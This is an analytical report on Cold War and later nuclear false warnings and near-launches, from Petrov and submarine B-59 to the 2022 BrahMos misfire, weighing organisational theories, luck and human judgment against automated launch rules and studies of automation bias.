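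Petrov described his part in interviews after the Soviet Union collapsed. He decided that the warning was false, partly because, as Kimball quotes him, "when people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles". He also distrusted the new system, and ground radars had not confirmed the launches. Kimball writes that Petrov refused to pass the alert to Moscow. In some interviews, though, Petrov said he telephoned headquarters and reported a malfunction, which would mean that his superiors learned of the alarm from someone who had already dismissed it. By most accounts, he then had to wait about 15 minutes until radars would have detected any real missiles.

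A retired Soviet general who had commanded the warning forces confirmed in the 1990s that the false alarm took place. What happened in the chain of command above Petrov is much less clear. A launch order would have had to go through the warning system's headquarters, the General Staff and the political leadership. Some accounts say that higher headquarters received the satellite data automatically, so others may have seen the same signal. No Soviet record made public appears to show that the alarm reached the country's leader, Yuri Andropov, or that missile forces changed their readiness.

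The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) states that "only a doubting overnight officer" stopped a Soviet launch. This assumes that everyone above the officer, Petrov, would have accepted an attack by five missiles that no radar could detect. Soviet engineers reportedly revised the software, and later satellites observed the same missile fields from a different angle.

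### The Norwegian rocket, January 1995

On 25 January 1995 scientists launched a large research rocket from Andøya, an island off northern Norway, to study the northern lights. A Russian early-warning radar detected it. The rocket was bigger and climbed much higher than earlier research rockets from the site, and its stages separated like those of a submarine-launched missile. In theory, an American attack could have begun with a single missile from those waters, carrying a nuclear warhead that would explode at high altitude to blind Russian radars. Norway had notified Russia of the launch weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the radar operators.

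The next day, President Boris Yeltsin announced that he had used his "nuclear briefcase" for the first time. The briefcase is a portable terminal that connects the president to the nuclear command system. The rocket flew away from Russia and came down near Spitsbergen after about 24 minutes. According to most accounts, the Russian military ruled out a threat within about the first ten minutes.

Some writers think this false warning came closer than any other to causing a nuclear launch, because it is the only one known to have reached a national leader's launch equipment. Sceptics reply that activating the briefcase opens a line for consultation but does not order a launch. A single rocket heading out to sea did not look much like an attack, especially in a year when relations with the United States were fairly good. There is no good evidence that Russian missile crews or submarines prepared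 to fire. The main source for the claim that the briefcase was activated is Yeltsin himself, who was fighting an unpopular war in Chechnya and had reason to show that he and his forces were alert. Kimball says only that Yeltsin "reported" activating the system.

The sceptics have the better case about how close Russia came to launching. But they can't dismiss the warning itself, because Norway sent its notice correctly and it still didn't reach the radar operators. Russia and Norway improved their notification procedures afterwards. In 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to open a joint centre in Moscow to share launch data, but it never opened.

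### Where the errors came in

On 13 January 2018, people across Hawaii received a telephone alert that a ballistic missile was on its way. An employee of the state's emergency agency had sent it during a drill he apparently mistook for a real attack. The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction to the same telephones. No warning system was at fault, and military warning centres had seen no launch, but emails in the National Security Archive's *Federal Response to Hawaii Missile False Alert* describe confusion at American military bases too. One officer at Pacific Command saw most of his yoga class run out, while other people in town kept getting coffee. The state afterwards required a second person to approve such alerts.

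| False warning | Cause | Where the error arose | What contradicted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thule, October 1960 | Natural phenomenon, the rising moon | Radar and its processing | Political context |
| Mount Hebo, October 1979 | Real object misread, probably a falling rocket body | Radar processing | No second radar saw it, and the time of impact passed |
| NORAD, November 1979 | Test data | Central computers | Raw satellite data and radars |
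| Kuril Islands, March 1980 | Real object misread, a Soviet training launch | Prediction of where it would land | The missiles landed in Kamchatka |
| NORAD, June 1980 | Hardware fault | Outgoing communications | Direct sensor data, and displays that disagreed |
| Soviet satellites, September 1983 | Natural phenomenon, reflected sunlight | Satellite | Too few missiles, and nothing on radar |
| Norway, January 1995 | Real object misread, a research rocket | Interpretation of a correct radar track | The rocket's path |
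| Hawaii, January 2018 | Human error | Public alert system | No launch on military sensors |

The false alarms of November 1979 and June 1980 reported the largest attacks and caused the most American forces to move. In both cases the sensors worked correctly, and the errors arose in equipment that handled their output, so better satellites and radars would not have prevented either alarm. Officers could correct the errors only because they could see the sensor data without going through the faulty equipment.

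Checking with a second type of sensor works well against a reflection or a broken part, because the second sensor should see nothing, but it helps less when the object is real. A satellite looking at Andøya in 1995, or at the Kuril Islands in March 1980, would have seen hot rocket exhaust and confirmed the launch. Officers had to wait to see where the rockets went before they could rule out an attack. With an intercontinental missile, they might have had several minutes to spare. In October 1979, they waited until the supposed missile should already have landed.

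## How close have crews and commanders come to firing by mistake?

Submarine captains and missile crews can fire nuclear weapons, which Petrov could not do at the Soviet satellite centre in 1983, and they often have less information than he had and nobody to ask. A near-launch is an event in which people or systems able to fire a nuclear weapon move towards doing so without a valid reason. Some accounts of near-launches are based on documents from the time, while others depend on one man's memory half a century later. The accounts also differ in how much more would have had to happen before anyone fired.

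### Submarine B-59, 27 October 1962

On 1 October 1962, four Soviet diesel submarines left their base near Murmansk for Cuba. Each carried 22 torpedoes, one of which had a nuclear warhead of about 15 kilotons, close to the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Three weeks later President Kennedy announced a naval blockade of Cuba, and American ships and aircraft stepped up their hunt for the submarines. Burr and Blanton write in *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2002) that nobody on the American side knew about the nuclear torpedoes.

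To make the submarines surface without attacking them, the Navy decided to drop practice depth charges, which have about the force of a hand grenade, and to send a sonar signal. Washington arranged to give Moscow the procedure on the evening of 23 October, and according to a National Security Archive chronology, the submarines received it from their headquarters two days later. Even so, the crew of B-59 thought they were under attack when the explosions began.

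The U.S. Navy's *Deck Log Book of the U.S.S. Beale* (1962) gives the times. The destroyer dropped five grenades at 16:59 and issued a sonar challenge at 17:10, but got no response to either. Another destroyer, the *Cony*, dropped five more grenades at 17:29. B-59 surfaced at 20:50 with its batteries almost flat.

Vadim Orlov, who led the radio-intercept team aboard, described those hours in *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)*, part of a 2002 Russian book. The temperature was 45 to 50°C in most compartments, only the emergency lights worked, and men fainted one after another from the bad air. Orlov compared the explosions to sitting in a metal barrel while somebody hit it with a sledgehammer. He estimated that the ordeal lasted about four hours, which matches the log.

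He recalled that one explosion was stronger than the rest, and that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, then lost his temper. Savitsky had failed to reach the General Staff in Moscow. He sent for the officer responsible for the nuclear torpedo and ordered him to make it ready, shouting that "maybe the war has already started up there". He then consulted the brigade's chief of staff, Vasili Arkhipov, who was aboard B-59, and the political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, and decided to surface.

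Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines, placed the crisis later, after B-59 had surfaced. In a 2012 interview that the National Security Archive summarises, he said that Savitsky was on the conning tower when American aircraft and ships closed in. Savitsky thought war had started and called for an urgent dive and the nuclear torpedo, but a signals officer with his equipment was blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling, not attacking, and called the captain back. In Ketov's version, the order never reached the torpedo officer.

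Both men could have been right, judging by the memories of two officers who were aboard, Anatoly Leonenko and Viktor Mikhailov. Peace News summarises their accounts, as reported in *Nuclear Folly* by the historian Serhii Plokhy. In that summary, Savitsky gave the order under water, changed his mind and surfaced. He gave it again when a patrol aircraft fired tracer bullets nearby and dropped blinding flash devices for its cameras. This time he got as far as the control room and had the torpedo aimed at the *Cony*. The *Cony* then signalled an apology for the aircraft's behaviour, and Arkhipov shouted down to stop. But The American Scholar's review of the same book says the signals officer blocked Savitsky's way down, rather than getting stuck behind him.

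Savitsky had died by 1997, when Arkhipov gave his only known public account. In *Presentation at the Conference on the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Arkhipov (1997) described 12 low passes by aircraft and more than 300 shells fired past the submarine. He mentioned an emergency dive only as something the captain could have ordered, and said the searchlights had left Savitsky too dazzled to order anything. He did not discuss his own part or the nuclear torpedo. He was defending the Navy's reputation against a newspaper story, so his silence is weak evidence that nothing happened.

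No known document from 1962 mentions an order to prepare the torpedo. The *Beale*'s log confirms the grenades and the searchlights, but records "illumination and photographic runs" by aircraft and no gunfire. A report that the submarine commanders drafted that December does not mention any incident on B-59. The National Security Archive infers that they meant to keep it secret, which is plausible, but the report would read the same if there had been no incident. In 2002, according to Burr and Blanton, the other commanders did not believe that Savitsky would have given such an order. Ketov, one of those commanders, said ten years later that Savitsky had given it.

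Savitsky probably called for the torpedo at least once, since three men who were aboard agree that he did. It is much less certain how far the crew got in preparing it, or what Arkhipov said to Savitsky. None of the three saw the exchange on the conning tower, and their accounts appeared decades later, when veterans had had time to compare memories.

Savitsky probably could not have fired on his own authority. Arms Control Wonk's *Another Book on the Cuban Missile Crisis* says that his vote, Arkhipov's and Maslennikov's all counted. According to The Maritime Executive's *Cuban Missile Crisis When Soviet Subs Nearly Used Nuclear Arms*, a designated officer also held the keys. Ketov recalled that crews could use the nuclear torpedo in three cases: if an attack holed the hull under water, if one holed it on the surface, or if Moscow ordered it. B-59's hull was intact, so under those rules Savitsky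 had no permission to fire.

The captain of another of the submarines, B-130, also ordered his crew to prepare torpedoes, including the nuclear one, apparently to impress his political officer. The officer guarding the weapon warned that they could not arm it without permission from headquarters. The captain then told his subordinates that he had never meant to use it, "because we would go up with it if we did". There is no sign that the torpedo required a code from Moscow, so the need for permission seems to have been a rule and not a physical lock. The decision was therefore left to a few exhausted men who could not find out whether a war had started.

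"A guy named Arkhipov saved the world," Thomas Blanton, the National Security Archive's director, told reporters in 2002 (Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers*). His claim assumes that the crew would have fired without Arkhipov and that a nuclear explosion at sea would have led to a general war. The second assumption is reasonable, since American carriers had their own nuclear depth charges and a reply was likely. The first is harder to support. Orlov thought the greater danger was an accident with the torpedo, caused by tired men working with failing equipment.

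### Two alarms on land, October 1962

Around midnight on 25 October, two days before the B-59 incident, a guard at an air defence centre in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm, which rang at other bases in the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, the miswired alarm sounded the klaxon that ordered fighters to take off. The pilots had been told that there would be no practice alerts during the crisis, so they assumed that war had begun. Their aircraft carried nuclear air-to-air rockets. After a call to Duluth established that there was no attack, an officer stopped the aircraft by driving towards the runway and flashing his headlights.

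Most versions of this story go back to Scott Sagan's book *The Limits of Safety* (1993), and few records from 1962 are publicly available to check it against. Even if the pilots had taken off, they would have had to find an aircraft, mistake it for a Soviet bomber and fire. Any aircraft they met over Wisconsin would almost certainly have been American.

John Bordne's story, if true, would be more alarming. Bordne served on Okinawa with a squadron that operated Mace cruise missiles, each with a warhead of about a megaton. *The Okinawa missiles of October* (Tovish, 2015) relays his account that a coded launch order arrived by radio a few hours into the midnight shift on 28 October, when it was still 27 October in Washington. The order appeared valid because its codes matched those the crew held. But Captain William Bassett, the senior officer on the shift, was suspicious because American forces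 had not gone to their highest alert level and some of the targets were outside the Soviet Union.

A lieutenant at another control centre, whose targets were all in the Soviet Union, rejected Bassett's authority and told his crew to go ahead. Bassett ordered armed men to shoot the lieutenant if he tried to launch. Bassett then telephoned the operations centre, demanded either a higher alert level or an order to stand down, and got the stand-down order. Bordne heard only one side of these calls, and Bassett died before the story became public.

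Surviving missile crewmen told Stars and Stripes that Bordne's account of a near launch on Okinawa was implausible (*Cold War missileers refute Okinawa near launch*). The newspaper found that others had ignored or hidden the crewmen's attempts to refute it. Its reporter wrote to a veterans' association, the TAC Missileers (2015), that all four crewmen he had reached so far said it could not have happened. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which had published Tovish's article, added a note calling the objections "substantive" and saying that Bordne stood by his account.

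A Kyodo News report, *U.S. Veterans Reveal 1962 Nuclear Close Call Dodged in Okinawa*, refers to testimony from "veterans" in the plural, but the detailed account of the launch order is Bordne's. He says more than one crew received the order, so members of other crews should remember it too. No document confirming the order has appeared. The story may have started with a real transmission error or an exercise, but the evidence is too weak to treat it as a known near-launch.

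### Able Archer, November 1983

In November 1983, about six weeks after Petrov's false alarm, NATO headquarters staff practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. Relations with the Soviet Union were very bad, and the United States was about to station new missiles in West Germany. Some historians think Soviet leaders feared that the exercise was cover for a real attack, and that they might have struck first.

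The main support for this view is a 1990 review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers. It concluded that the United States might have unintentionally put its relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger". The phrase comes from the National Security Archive's *Able Archer and Soviet War Scare, 1983* (2015), published when the Archive got the review released after a 12-year effort.

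According to the review, as reported in The Week's *Newly declassified documents reveal how America missed a major nuclear war scare*, Soviet forces raised their readiness during the exercise, moved nuclear weapons from storage to forward positions and flew far more reconnaissance missions than usual. They also suspended air traffic in the Soviet Union, and Warsaw Pact air defence units went on alert. At the time, the CIA dismissed the air defence alert as a standard response to an exercise.

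Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief for American air forces in Europe, noticed unusual activity among Soviet air units and advised against raising the American alert level in response. If the Soviets were taking precautions out of real fear, a matching American alert could have made them more afraid. According to Nukewatch's *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on 1983 Nuclear War Scare with Soviets*, Perroots later set out his concerns in a memorandum that the board cited.

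Sceptics include the historians Vojtech Mastny and Simon Miles. In "The War Scare That Wasn't" (2020), Miles uses archives from former Warsaw Pact countries to argue that the Soviet side followed the exercise closely and recognised it as one. NATO held it every year. Soviet leaders also had reason to exaggerate their fears in public, because they wanted to turn Western Europeans against the new missiles. The National Security Archive (2013) argues that the 1983 exercise was not routine and had at least four new features, including new procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. But new procedures could have drawn extra Soviet attention without convincing anyone in Moscow that an attack was coming.

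The board read hundreds of documents and held more than 75 interviews with American and British officials, according to its own description, which the National Security Archive reproduces. Those officials were much better able to report what Soviet units did than what Soviet leaders believed. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer spying for Britain, reported in early 1984 that the fear was real, but he had been working in London, not among the leadership. American intelligence agencies remained divided. President Reagan wondered whether "maybe they are scared of us", according to documents from the National Security Archive.

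The military precautions were probably real and went beyond what Western analysts were used to seeing. But there is no good evidence that Soviet leaders were preparing to order a strike, so the sceptics are more convincing on that point.

### Fifty missiles out of contact, October 2010

Early on 23 October 2010, launch crews at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost normal contact with 50 Minuteman III missiles, a ninth of the country's land-based force. Five underground control centres share responsibility for a squadron and take turns sending each missile an electronic query about its condition. An Air Force spokesman told DVIDS, the US military's news service, that one centre "didn't wait to take its turn". The queries collided, and Air & Space Forces Magazine compares the result to 50 people speaking at once on the same walkie-talkie frequency.

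The crews took about 45 minutes to isolate the fault. General Frank Klotz said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Closer to the Root Cause* that contact returned once the crews had shut down the faulty centre. Investigators suspected a circuit board. DefenceTalk reports that the same type of part had failed at two other control centres in the late 1990s.

The Air Force says in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Pentagon* that it never lost the ability to launch the 50 Minuteman missiles. Arms Control Wonk's *Out of Control* (2010) reports that the journalist Marc Ambinder's sources told him the crews could no longer communicate with them. Both statements could be true, because an aircraft can also send launch commands to Minuteman missiles. The failure did not move any missile towards launch. During a crisis, though, commanders could mistake a loss of contact with 50 missiles for sabotage or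 the start of an attack. There was no such crisis in 2010, and officials did not brief the White House until three days later.

### India fires a missile into Pakistan, March 2022

On 9 March 2022 the Indian Air Force accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile into Pakistan. It crashed near the city of Mian Channu, damaging some civilian property but killing nobody. The missile was unarmed, according to *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan* (Kimball, 2022). The incident is nevertheless the clearest case of one nuclear-armed state accidentally firing a missile into another's territory.

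After accidentally firing a BrahMos missile into Pakistan, India first blamed a "technical malfunction" during routine maintenance. In August, after an inquiry, it dismissed three officers, blaming them for departing from standard procedures (Kadidal, 2022). The Air Force told the Delhi High Court that the missiles were on a mobile launcher about to travel by road, with their combat connectors still attached to a junction box, according to Samaa TV's *IAF admits this failure behind accidental BrahMos missile firing into Pakistan*. The connectors should have been disconnected before the move, but the convoy commander had not made sure this was done.

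One of the dismissed officers, Wing Commander Abhinav Sharma, told the court that he could not have prevented the firing. According to Kazmi, who writes for a Pakistani think tank, Sharma said that two colleagues had overridden safety pop-ups and a bright red warning about firing a live weapon. Sharma was contesting his dismissal, so he had reason to blame others. If he was right, the equipment detected the danger and people ignored it. Either way, an ordinary mistake with a connector left a missile able to fire when nobody intended an attack.

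Pakistan did not fire back. Its military announced the crash on 10 March, and India admitted responsibility only on 11 March, in a statement that DW's *India reports 'accidental firing' of missile into Pakistan* (2022) quotes. The two armies had a hotline, but India apparently did not use it to warn Pakistan during the flight or soon after. The missile flew for only a few minutes, so even a prompt call might have come too late to affect Pakistan's first reaction, but it could still have helped Pakistani commanders decide afterwards whether a second missile was likely.

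Pakistan demanded a joint investigation, which India did not accept. India's government later told the court that the accident could have led to a "warlike situation" (The Wire's *Misfired BrahMos Which Landed in Pakistan Could Have Led to Warlike Situation*). The government was defending the dismissals, so it had an interest in stressing how serious the mistake was. But the risk was real, because Pakistani radar operators could not have seen what the missile carried.

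### Evidence and distance from launch

The table gives the best available evidence for each case and the main steps that remained before anyone could have fired a nuclear weapon. The step counts are rough because a step can be anything from flipping a single switch to a national leader's decision.

| Case | Evidence | Steps still needed |
|---|---|---|
| B-59, 1962 | Contemporary documents for the encounter, several witnesses for the order | About three: the other senior officers consent, the torpedo officer arms the weapon, the captain gives the command to fire |
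| Volk Field, 1962 | One researcher's account, with few public documents | About three: take-off, mistaking an aircraft for a Soviet bomber, firing |
| Okinawa, 1962 | One main witness, whom other veterans contradict | One or two, if the story is true: a crew turns its keys on an order that looks valid |
| Able Archer, 1983 | Documents for the Soviet precautions, disputed evidence for the leaders' fears | At least three: leaders decide that an attack is coming, they order a strike, crews carry it out |
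| Minuteman outage, 2010 | Official statements at the time | The whole sequence, from a warning to a valid order |
| BrahMos, 2022 | Statements by both governments and Indian court filings | At least three: Pakistan takes the missile for an attack, it retaliates, one side uses nuclear weapons |

The Okinawa story has the fewest steps remaining before firing and the weakest evidence. B-59 is the most serious of the cases with reasonably good evidence. Its three remaining steps were not independent safeguards, because they depended on men who were suffering from the same heat and bad air and had the same reasons to think war had begun.

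## Did human judgment prevent disaster?

Arkhipov and Petrov are the standard examples of people who stopped a disaster that machines and procedures would have allowed. If they deserve that reputation, automating launch decisions would remove the safeguard that mattered most. But some researchers credit well-run organisations instead, and others credit luck.

### Normal accidents and reliable organisations

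The sociologist Charles Perrow gave the most pessimistic account in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which he wrote after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. He argued that systems with two properties will sooner or later have serious accidents, however careful their operators are. The first is complexity, meaning that parts affect each other in ways designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. In 2007, for example, a software fault made eight F-22 fighters lose their navigation and some of their communications when they crossed the International Date Line. The second is tight coupling, which Horowitz and colleagues define as one action directly causing another with little time, visibility or opportunity for people to step in.

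Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, studied organisations that seemed to prove Perrow wrong, such as air traffic control and the Navy's aircraft carriers. Their work was dangerous and fast-moving, but they had very few disasters. The researchers attributed this to constant training, overlapping checks, and letting whoever knew most make the decision, whatever their rank. People could also admit mistakes safely. In one often-repeated story, a seaman reported that he had lost a tool on a carrier's deck. The ship diverted its aircraft to land bases until the crew found it, and the seaman received a public commendation the next day. The researchers' view became known as high-reliability theory.

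Scott Sagan tested both accounts in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He chose American nuclear forces because they looked like a hard case for Perrow's theory. They had gone four decades without an accidental war, and they had the money, discipline and concern for safety that high-reliability researchers consider important. If Perrow was right, the files should still contain serious near misses that nobody had foreseen, and signs that the organisations had learned little from them. Sagan found plenty of both and concluded that the evidence favoured Perrow. He thought secrecy and fear of blame made learning harder, because officers had reasons to play down failures.

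His most useful finding is that redundancy, the practice of adding backups and extra checks, also adds parts that can fail or affect the others unexpectedly. During the Cuban missile crisis, the Air Force hastily turned several radars towards Cuba to cover a gap in its warning system. On 28 October 1962, operators at one of them, in New Jersey, told NORAD that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Florida. They had been running a test tape of such an attack when a real satellite came over the horizon, and they confused the two. The predicted time of impact passed without an explosion. The bomber that crashed at Thule was also a safeguard, because its job was to check on the radar there.

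Other cases fit the same pattern. The false warning of June 1980 began in a message that NORAD sent constantly to check that its lines were working. At Volk Field, the alarm that nearly sent nuclear-armed fighters into the air was meant to protect bases from sabotage. Sagan added in a 2004 article that people take less care when they believe somebody else is checking, which describes Minot well. He also wrote that an organisation may take more risks once it feels better protected.

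In his reply to the book, "A Strawman Speaks Up", La Porte objected that he and his colleagues had described how a few unusually reliable organisations worked, and had never claimed that good management could prevent every accident. The two theories are also hard to test against each other. When officers dismiss a false warning within minutes, Perrow's supporters can cite the warning as evidence, and his critics can cite the dismissal.

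Sagan's evidence is strong on how faults arise, since nobody predicted most of the ones in this record, and weaker on whether they would have led to a launch. The American warning system was complex, and in November 1979 an error in one computer reached several command posts almost at once. But the last stage was not tightly coupled, because a launch still required people, and they had time to check the warning. Horowitz and colleagues point out that automation can couple components more tightly and speed events up to machine pace. An automated launch system would therefore keep the complexity that produced the false warnings and lose much of the slack that let officers correct them.

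### Luck or good management?

Lewis, Williams and colleagues (2014) argued in *Too Close for Comfort*, a report for the think tank Chatham House, that the world had been lucky. They listed 13 incidents between 1962 and 2002 in which they thought somebody had nearly used nuclear weapons. In several, they wrote, the world was saved by "individual decision-making, often in disobedience of protocol and political guidance".

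Their list of 13 cases mixes different dangers. Only four were false warnings from sensors or computers. Five were at least partly escalating conflicts, such as the Arab–Israeli war of 1973. During that war, according to an aide to one of Prime Minister Golda Meir's advisers, the Israeli defence minister, Moshe Dayan, asked to begin preparations for a nuclear demonstration, and Meir refused. Human judgment mattered there too, but Meir was rejecting a colleague's proposal rather than a false warning from a machine.

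Lewis and colleagues include the less familiar case of Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet intelligence officer who spied for Britain and the United States. His handlers had told him to signal an imminent Soviet attack by making two telephone calls a minute apart, with three short breaths in each. The calls came in November 1962, after his arrest. The head of the British intelligence station in Moscow guessed that the Soviets had broken Penkovsky's codes and did not tell London, although he was supposed to. Lewis and colleagues praise his judgment. But Penkovsky's CIA handler also received the calls and followed procedure by reporting them. This did not start a war either, because the handler's superiors also wanted more evidence. Their further checks led to the capture and expulsion of an American diplomat.

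Benoît Pelopidas, one of the Chatham House authors, took the argument further in *The unbearable lightness of luck* (2017). He warned that overconfidence in the ability to control nuclear weapons is itself dangerous, and found it particularly acute in France. He counts an outcome as lucky not only if it was an unlikely success, but also if it did not depend on the controls that officials rely on, or if it happened because those controls failed. Arkhipov's presence on B-59 was lucky in this sense, because he could have sailed in any of the four submarines and nobody put him there to restrain the captain.

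The French analyst Bruno Tertrais (2017), in *“On the brink”—really?*, rejected the luck explanation. He reviewed several dozen alleged crises and technical incidents and judged that they ranged from not so close to very distant, and that the people in charge of the weapons had, with rare exceptions, been careful. The historian Francis Gavin (2020), in *How Dangerous?*, also wrote that there had arguably been no real threat of thermonuclear war since the Cuban missile crisis.

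Much of this dispute is about whether a cautious officer counts as luck or as part of the system. Tertrais, who credits the system, has the better case on the American false warnings of 1979 and 1980. The officers who dismissed them disobeyed nobody. Their job was to compare the warning with other data, and NORAD had trained them to do it. Pelopidas's argument for luck is more convincing for B-59, where tired men had to decide without information from Moscow.

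Accidents that damaged weapons are a separate case. Arms Control Wonk (2019) asked how so many could have happened without a nuclear explosion, unless through luck every time. Part of the reason is that many of the bombs had no nuclear core, but at Goldsboro both the weapons' design and chance helped prevent an explosion.

Bennett, a political scientist, writes that the known close calls are a biased and incomplete sample because governments keep many records secret, and he expects the true number to be higher. The missing cases might change the balance of evidence. They could include worse incidents, but also many that officers quickly dismissed.

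### What people got wrong, and how they put it right

People also caused many of the failures that other people corrected. NORAD staff ran test software on live computers, crews at Minot skipped their checks, an employee in Hawaii sent out a false missile alert, and an Indian convoy commander left missiles connected before a move. On B-59, Savitsky called for the nuclear torpedo and Arkhipov calmed him down.

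It is more useful to ask how people noticed errors than to compare the number of errors with the number of corrections. That comparison would not show whether people make the system safer, since every correction requires an error. In most cases, people noticed by looking at something the fault had not affected, such as raw sensor data or, at Barksdale, the missile itself. Their judgment would have been worth much less without that separate source of information.

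Petrov had less to go on. Nazir and Imtiaz (2026), in *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, give the popular reading of his case, in which human judgment kept a computer error from causing a nuclear exchange. They say he overrode the warning because he knew how the satellites worked and that they could fail, and because he was afraid and understood what nuclear war meant. That is plausible, but their claim that a retaliatory strike would otherwise have been "almost certain" is much less so. Even Lewis and colleagues, who are sympathetic to the luck argument, accept that someone above Petrov might have reached the same conclusion.

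Petrov reported a malfunction even though, according to Horowitz and colleagues, he put the odds that the attack was real at 50/50. He was probably weighing the consequences of each mistake as well as the evidence. A machine could do this only if its designers had decided in advance how much worse it is to start a nuclear war by mistake than to respond late to a real attack.

Most officials may not be as cautious as Petrov. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of about 2,000 national security officials, found them overwhelmingly overconfident and especially prone to false positives, or accepting false things as true. Two minutes of training significantly improved their performance. The study tested general judgments about uncertainty, not responses to warning displays, so it is weak evidence about trained duty officers, but it is still a good reason not to treat Petrov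 as typical.

### The record under an automatic rule

One way to judge what people contributed is to suppose that a machine had been in their place, treating any warning above the system's own threshold as a real attack. The table applies this rule to the main false warnings and shows whether requiring confirmation from a second sensor would have prevented the mistake. The entries are inferences from the known facts of each case, not research findings. "Fires" means only that the machine would have accepted the attack as real.

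| False warning | Simple rule | With a second sensor required |
|---|---|---|
| Thule, October 1960 | Probably fires | No working satellite network existed to check against |
| Mount Hebo, October 1979 | Fires, on a high-confidence report of one missile | Probably stops, since no second radar confirmed the track |
| NORAD, November 1979 | Fires | Stops if the machine reads the sensors directly, but may fire if it reads the central computer |
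| Kuril Islands, March 1980 | Cannot tell, because the predicted landing area only partly covered North America | Does not stop it, since the missiles were real |
| NORAD, June 1980 | Fires on 3 June and again on 6 June | Stops, if the machine reads the sensors directly |
| Soviet satellites, September 1983 | Fires | Stops, if the machine waits for radar |
| Norway, January 1995 | Cannot tell, because the Russian threshold is not public | Probably does not stop it, since the rocket was real |
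| Hawaii, January 2018 | Does not fire, because military sensors showed nothing | Not needed |

The simple rule does badly, because it fires, or probably fires, in five of the eight rows. It does better than a person only in Hawaii, where a person made the mistake and the sensors were right.

The Strategic Air Command followed a version of this rule for its bombers until the faulty chip of June 1980 made crews start their engines twice in four days. It then adopted something close to the rule in the last column. Because bomber crews can switch their engines off again, the first rule only wasted some fuel and caused a great deal of alarm.

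Adding a second sensor helps a lot, but it raises two difficulties that the table doesn't show. A designer working before November 1979 might easily have connected both sensors to the central computer that failed, since it already combined their data. In 1983, waiting for radar would have taken about 15 minutes, while Lewis and colleagues put the Soviet leadership's time to retaliate at eight to ten minutes. Waiting would therefore have made the machine safe by giving up most of the advantage of satellite warning.

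A designer could also require a minimum number of incoming missiles before the machine responds. That would have excluded the single missile reported at Mount Hebo, the five reported to Petrov, and the Norwegian rocket. It would not have excluded the November 1979 alarm, when the display showed a full-scale attack, and probably not the Thule alarm. An enemy would also know how small an attack the machine would ignore.

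These comparisons count against the strongest claims for human judgment. A programmer could write into software most of the reasons officers had for disbelieving a warning, such as displays that disagreed, a predicted impact that never came, or even Petrov's argument about five missiles. But the programmer would have to think of the right reason before the fault occurred, while the officers could use whatever was relevant that night, including Khrushchev's presence in New York.

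### Do people still doubt a machine that advises them?

Keeping a person in the loop helps only if that person can still disagree with the machine's output. People can accept that output when other evidence should raise doubts, which is called automation bias, or reject good advice because it comes from a machine, which is called algorithm aversion.

On 3 July 1988, during a fight with Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) uses this as an example of algorithm aversion, stating that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this. The Navy's investigation supports a narrower claim. The recorded data showed the aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but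 members of the crew reported that it was descending and that it was an Iranian F-14 fighter. They seem to have misread the system under stress rather than distrusted it, though either error would have made its correct output useless.

Human judgment failed to prevent two accidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when American Patriot air-defence missiles shot down a British and an American aircraft in separate incidents, killing three airmen. Horowitz and colleagues write that people had the final decision to fire in both cases but trusted incorrect signals from their automated radar systems. Army investigators found a culture of "trusting the system without question" among Patriot crews. By some accounts, the second battery had been left in automatic firing mode, so it fired as soon as the crew readied the launchers. If so, that crew had less control over the decision to fire than the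 phrase "in the loop" suggests.

Both accidents involved a few minutes of confusion in combat, so they cannot show how common either bias is. Experiments can measure this, although under much milder conditions. In early flight-simulator studies, people with a very good but imperfect automated aid missed problems it did not flag. They also followed its recommendations when their training suggested it was wrong.

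*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a much larger test, of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which they had seven or ten seconds and could see only part of the aircraft. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from a human analyst or an AI system, and could change their answer. The experimenters described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and chose at random whether its advice was right or wrong.

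People with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to change an answer after AI advice, with an estimated chance of 25 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for those with the least background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. People who did well in the practice rounds changed their answers less often.

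These figures include every change of answer, even sensible ones. The task was also very hard for most participants. They averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, compared with 2.5 expected from guessing. Somebody who is guessing has good reason to take advice from a system described as well tested, so the experiment is better evidence about when people defer to AI than about when they defer too much.

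Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the original survey. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on AI advice in 3.9 per cent of the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer for themselves, against 9.0 per cent for the comparison group.

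Those percentages include rounds in which the AI was right. In a statistical model limited to wrong advice, the estimates are 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public. These estimates still include people whose first answer was wrong, and because there were only two possible answers, the wrong advice agreed with them. The experiment comes closest to Petrov's position when the AI contradicted someone who was right. If first answers were about as accurate as in the practice rounds, roughly one cadet in nine and one member of the public in three gave up a correct answer in that situation.

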